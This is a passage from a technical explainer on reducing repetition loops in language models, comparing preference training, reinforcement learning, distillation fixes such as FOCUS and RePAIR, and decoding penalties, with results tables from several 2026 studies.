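Supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference, because it trains a model on good responses but doesn't penalize loops. For preference training, the developers generated six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding. Another model scored them, and the best became the preferred response. If any response looped, it became the rejected one, regardless of its score. This stage removed about 70% of the remaining loops.

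Reinforcement learning then removed over 90% of the remaining loops. The developers added a penalty for repeated sequences early in this stage, but rewards for correct answers may also have helped, since a run that loops before giving an answer gets no reward. The announcement does not separate these effects. Rewards for correct answers are not always enough. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which also went through reinforcement learning, still looped often in tests by Pipis and colleagues.

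Liquid AI's main argument for the newer method is that it takes less work and computation than reinforcement learning, which needs carefully balanced rewards and requires the model to generate new attempts throughout training.

For agents, the rejected item can be a single action. Chen and colleagues' DeLoop method searches an agent's runs for repeated calls that return the same result. If the agent later breaks out of the loop, the call that broke it becomes the preferred action and the repeated call the rejected one. Training presents both as possible continuations of the history just before the repeated call. In one example, the agent escaped by marking a location as visited, which it could have done earlier. A run can supply a useful pair even if the agent fails the task. But loops the agent never escapes supply no pairs, so the method can't train directly on the worst cases.

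In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used whole responses to train models that transcribe scanned pages, with looping transcripts as the rejected examples wherever possible. The table shows the share of 496 test pages on which each model looped until it reached the length limit.

| Model | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 34.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
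| Nanonets-OCR2, 3B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| olmOCR-2, 7B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Preference training reduced looping in all five models, although some of the reductions were only three pages. In the smaller Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning had first raised the number of looping pages from 3 to 16, and preference training lowered it only to 7. Supervised fine-tuning that trained only an adapter raised Gemma's looping rate from 34% to 52%.

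### When fine-tuning causes loops

Li and Liu (2026) report a more extreme case in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to summarise financial reports, using different amounts and kinds of data. They trained one version on 3,500 synthetic examples, all in the same professional style. They read its summaries of 27 synthetic reports, and all 27 repeated one sentence pattern until they reached the length limit. On extracts from real company filings, the model did this only occasionally.

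Neither the amount of data nor its style seems to have caused the loops on its own. A version trained on 1,000 examples of the same kind did not loop, and neither did one trained on 3,500 examples that also included questions about finance and calculations. Li and Liu conclude that the model had learned the sentence structure of the examples but not when to stop. This fits the contrast between synthetic and real reports, since the synthetic ones closely resembled the training data. But the finding rests on one training run and greedy decoding, and the researchers noticed the loops while reading outputs, not in a planned test.

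The loops also made the model look more truthful. By the study's main measure, 64.6% of summaries from the looping version contained invented amounts of money, compared with 82.5% from the version with 1,000 examples. The repeated sentences were mostly accurate, and a summary that repeats one accurate sentence has less room for invented figures. Li and Liu therefore warn against reading the lower rate as an improvement.

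They suggest that a repetition penalty could stop these loops without retraining. More varied training data might prevent them, judging by the version trained on mixed data, but that version invented amounts in 90.8% of its summaries, so it was no more useful.

### Repairing pruned models

Developers often retrain a pruned model by distillation, with the original model as the teacher. *FOCUS & RePAIR* argues that this training can make loops more likely, and it treats entering a loop and staying in it as separate problems.

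Let $R$ be the probability that a text enters a loop, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying in the loop at any one step, and $\ell$ the number of steps in a row that it takes for the text to count as repetitive. Then

$$P(\text{repetitive}) \le R\,\rho^{\,\ell}$$

Suppose a model enters a loop in 20% of texts, stays in it with a probability of 0.99 per step, and needs 60 steps. At most 11% of its texts will be repetitive. Halving the entry rate lowers this to 5.5%, while reducing the probability of staying from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers it to 0.9%. (The formula considers only the first loop in a text, so a model that enters several could exceed this limit.)

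Distillation can make a model more likely to sample a bad token and enter a loop. If $q$ is the teacher's probability for a token and $p$ the student's, the usual loss is the sum of $q \log(q/p)$ over all tokens, so a token with a teacher probability of 0.001 counts far less than one with 0.5. A pruned student that can't match the teacher exactly may give too much probability to tokens that the teacher would avoid, and sampling one of them can lead into a loop.

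The student may also strongly favor one token where the teacher gives two tokens similar probabilities. For example, where the teacher gives them 0.45 and 0.40, the student might give them 0.90 and 0.05. Top-p sampling at 0.9 then always picks the first token, so the model can no longer leave a loop at this point by sampling the second.

FOCUS addresses the first problem by multiplying each term of the loss by $q^\beta + (1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the token. With both exponents at 15, this weight is 0.86 when $q$ is 0.01 or 0.99, but only 0.00006 when $q$ is 0.5. The student therefore learns mostly from tokens with a teacher probability close to 0 or 1.

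RePAIR addresses the second problem with pairs of continuations. When the pruned model loops, the researchers cut its text just before the first repetition and let the original model continue from there. Training then makes the original model's continuation more probable than the loop. Antidoom takes its alternatives from the model under repair, whereas RePAIR takes them from a stronger model.

The researchers removed a quarter of the width of Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it in several ways and had it continue 1,000 Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens each. They counted a text as repetitive if repeats of one phrase made up at least 30% of it.

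| Training after pruning | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| Distillation with unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.67 |
| Distillation with DITTO | 5.3% | 22.07 |
| Distillation with RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS with DITTO | 0.5% | 22.88 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

FOCUS and RePAIR each worked better than the older methods added to ordinary distillation. When used with FOCUS, though, DITTO did as well as RePAIR on this measure. FOCUS and RePAIR together also reduced repetition to below 1% in a Qwen model and in a smaller Llama model pruned in two other ways.

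The effects of FOCUS and RePAIR overlap more than the theory suggests. In a test that repeated sentences ten times, FOCUS alone slowed the rise in the probability of staying in the loop, and adding RePAIR slowed it further.

Less repetition didn't clearly mean better text. In comparisons judged by a large model, FOCUS and ordinary distillation each won 40.1% of the time, and the combination beat FOCUS alone by 41.4% to 36.0%. The texts were 100 tokens long, which is too short to show whether the method prevents loops that run for thousands of tokens.

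For a pruned model, it may be better to try changes to decoding before training. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that looped after pruning. Applying a presence penalty over a window of about 20,000 tokens raised the number of development problems it solved from 71 to 86 and cut the number of loops that reached the limit from 44 to 25. The researchers also tried stopping a response as soon as it looped and drawing a new one, up to three draws in total. This requires no training and works when a problem causes loops in only some draws.

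### What the training costs

Liquid AI stops training against loops when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of the examples. Stopping there typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to damage the model and often caused new loops. The overtrained Qwen3.5-4B that Lazaridis and colleagues tested is an extreme case.

Even when training is done well, it can expose new triggers. When "Wait" becomes less likely at the start of a loop, the model picks another token, and the text that follows may contain a loop that the model had never reached before. Liquid AI therefore recommends collecting new loops from the trained model and training again. Each round also risks overtraining.

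Very small models may have little room for this kind of repair. In *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, the hobbyist Quazim0t0 applied final token preference optimization to a model with 86 million parameters. The tether in the table is the term that holds the other tokens' scores in place.

| Strength of the tether | Greedy outputs that looped | Score for reusing relevant context | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
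| No training | 64% | 0.076 | – |
| 3.0 | 52% | 0.075 | −0.1% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 0.010 | +5.8% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0.000 | +15.4% |

As loops became rarer, the model almost stopped reusing relevant information from its context. This would make sense if the same copying mechanism produces both behaviors. The test used only 90 outputs per version, however, and the loop detector missed some repetition, such as a sentence about carrots followed by the same sentence about potatoes. Quazim0t0 now relies on the sampler to handle most loops, since it removed all the detected ones without any training.

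This training, like a penalty, gives a model no new knowledge. Liquid AI attributes its benchmark gains entirely to the model reaching answers it could already produce. The training examples support this explanation, because each one changes the preference for a single next token and contains no new mathematics.

An experiment by jiguack gives an idea of how often a stuck model can already produce the correct answer. The original Qwen3.5-9B solved 27 of 49 AIME problems and failed to finish the other 22. When the software ended the reasoning at the limit and wrote the opening words of a final answer, the model completed it correctly on 8 of the 22. Most of the other answers were close, including one that was off by 1. The model might have solved some of those problems if it had kept reasoning without looping, but jiguack had not yet tested whether the trained model would solve them.
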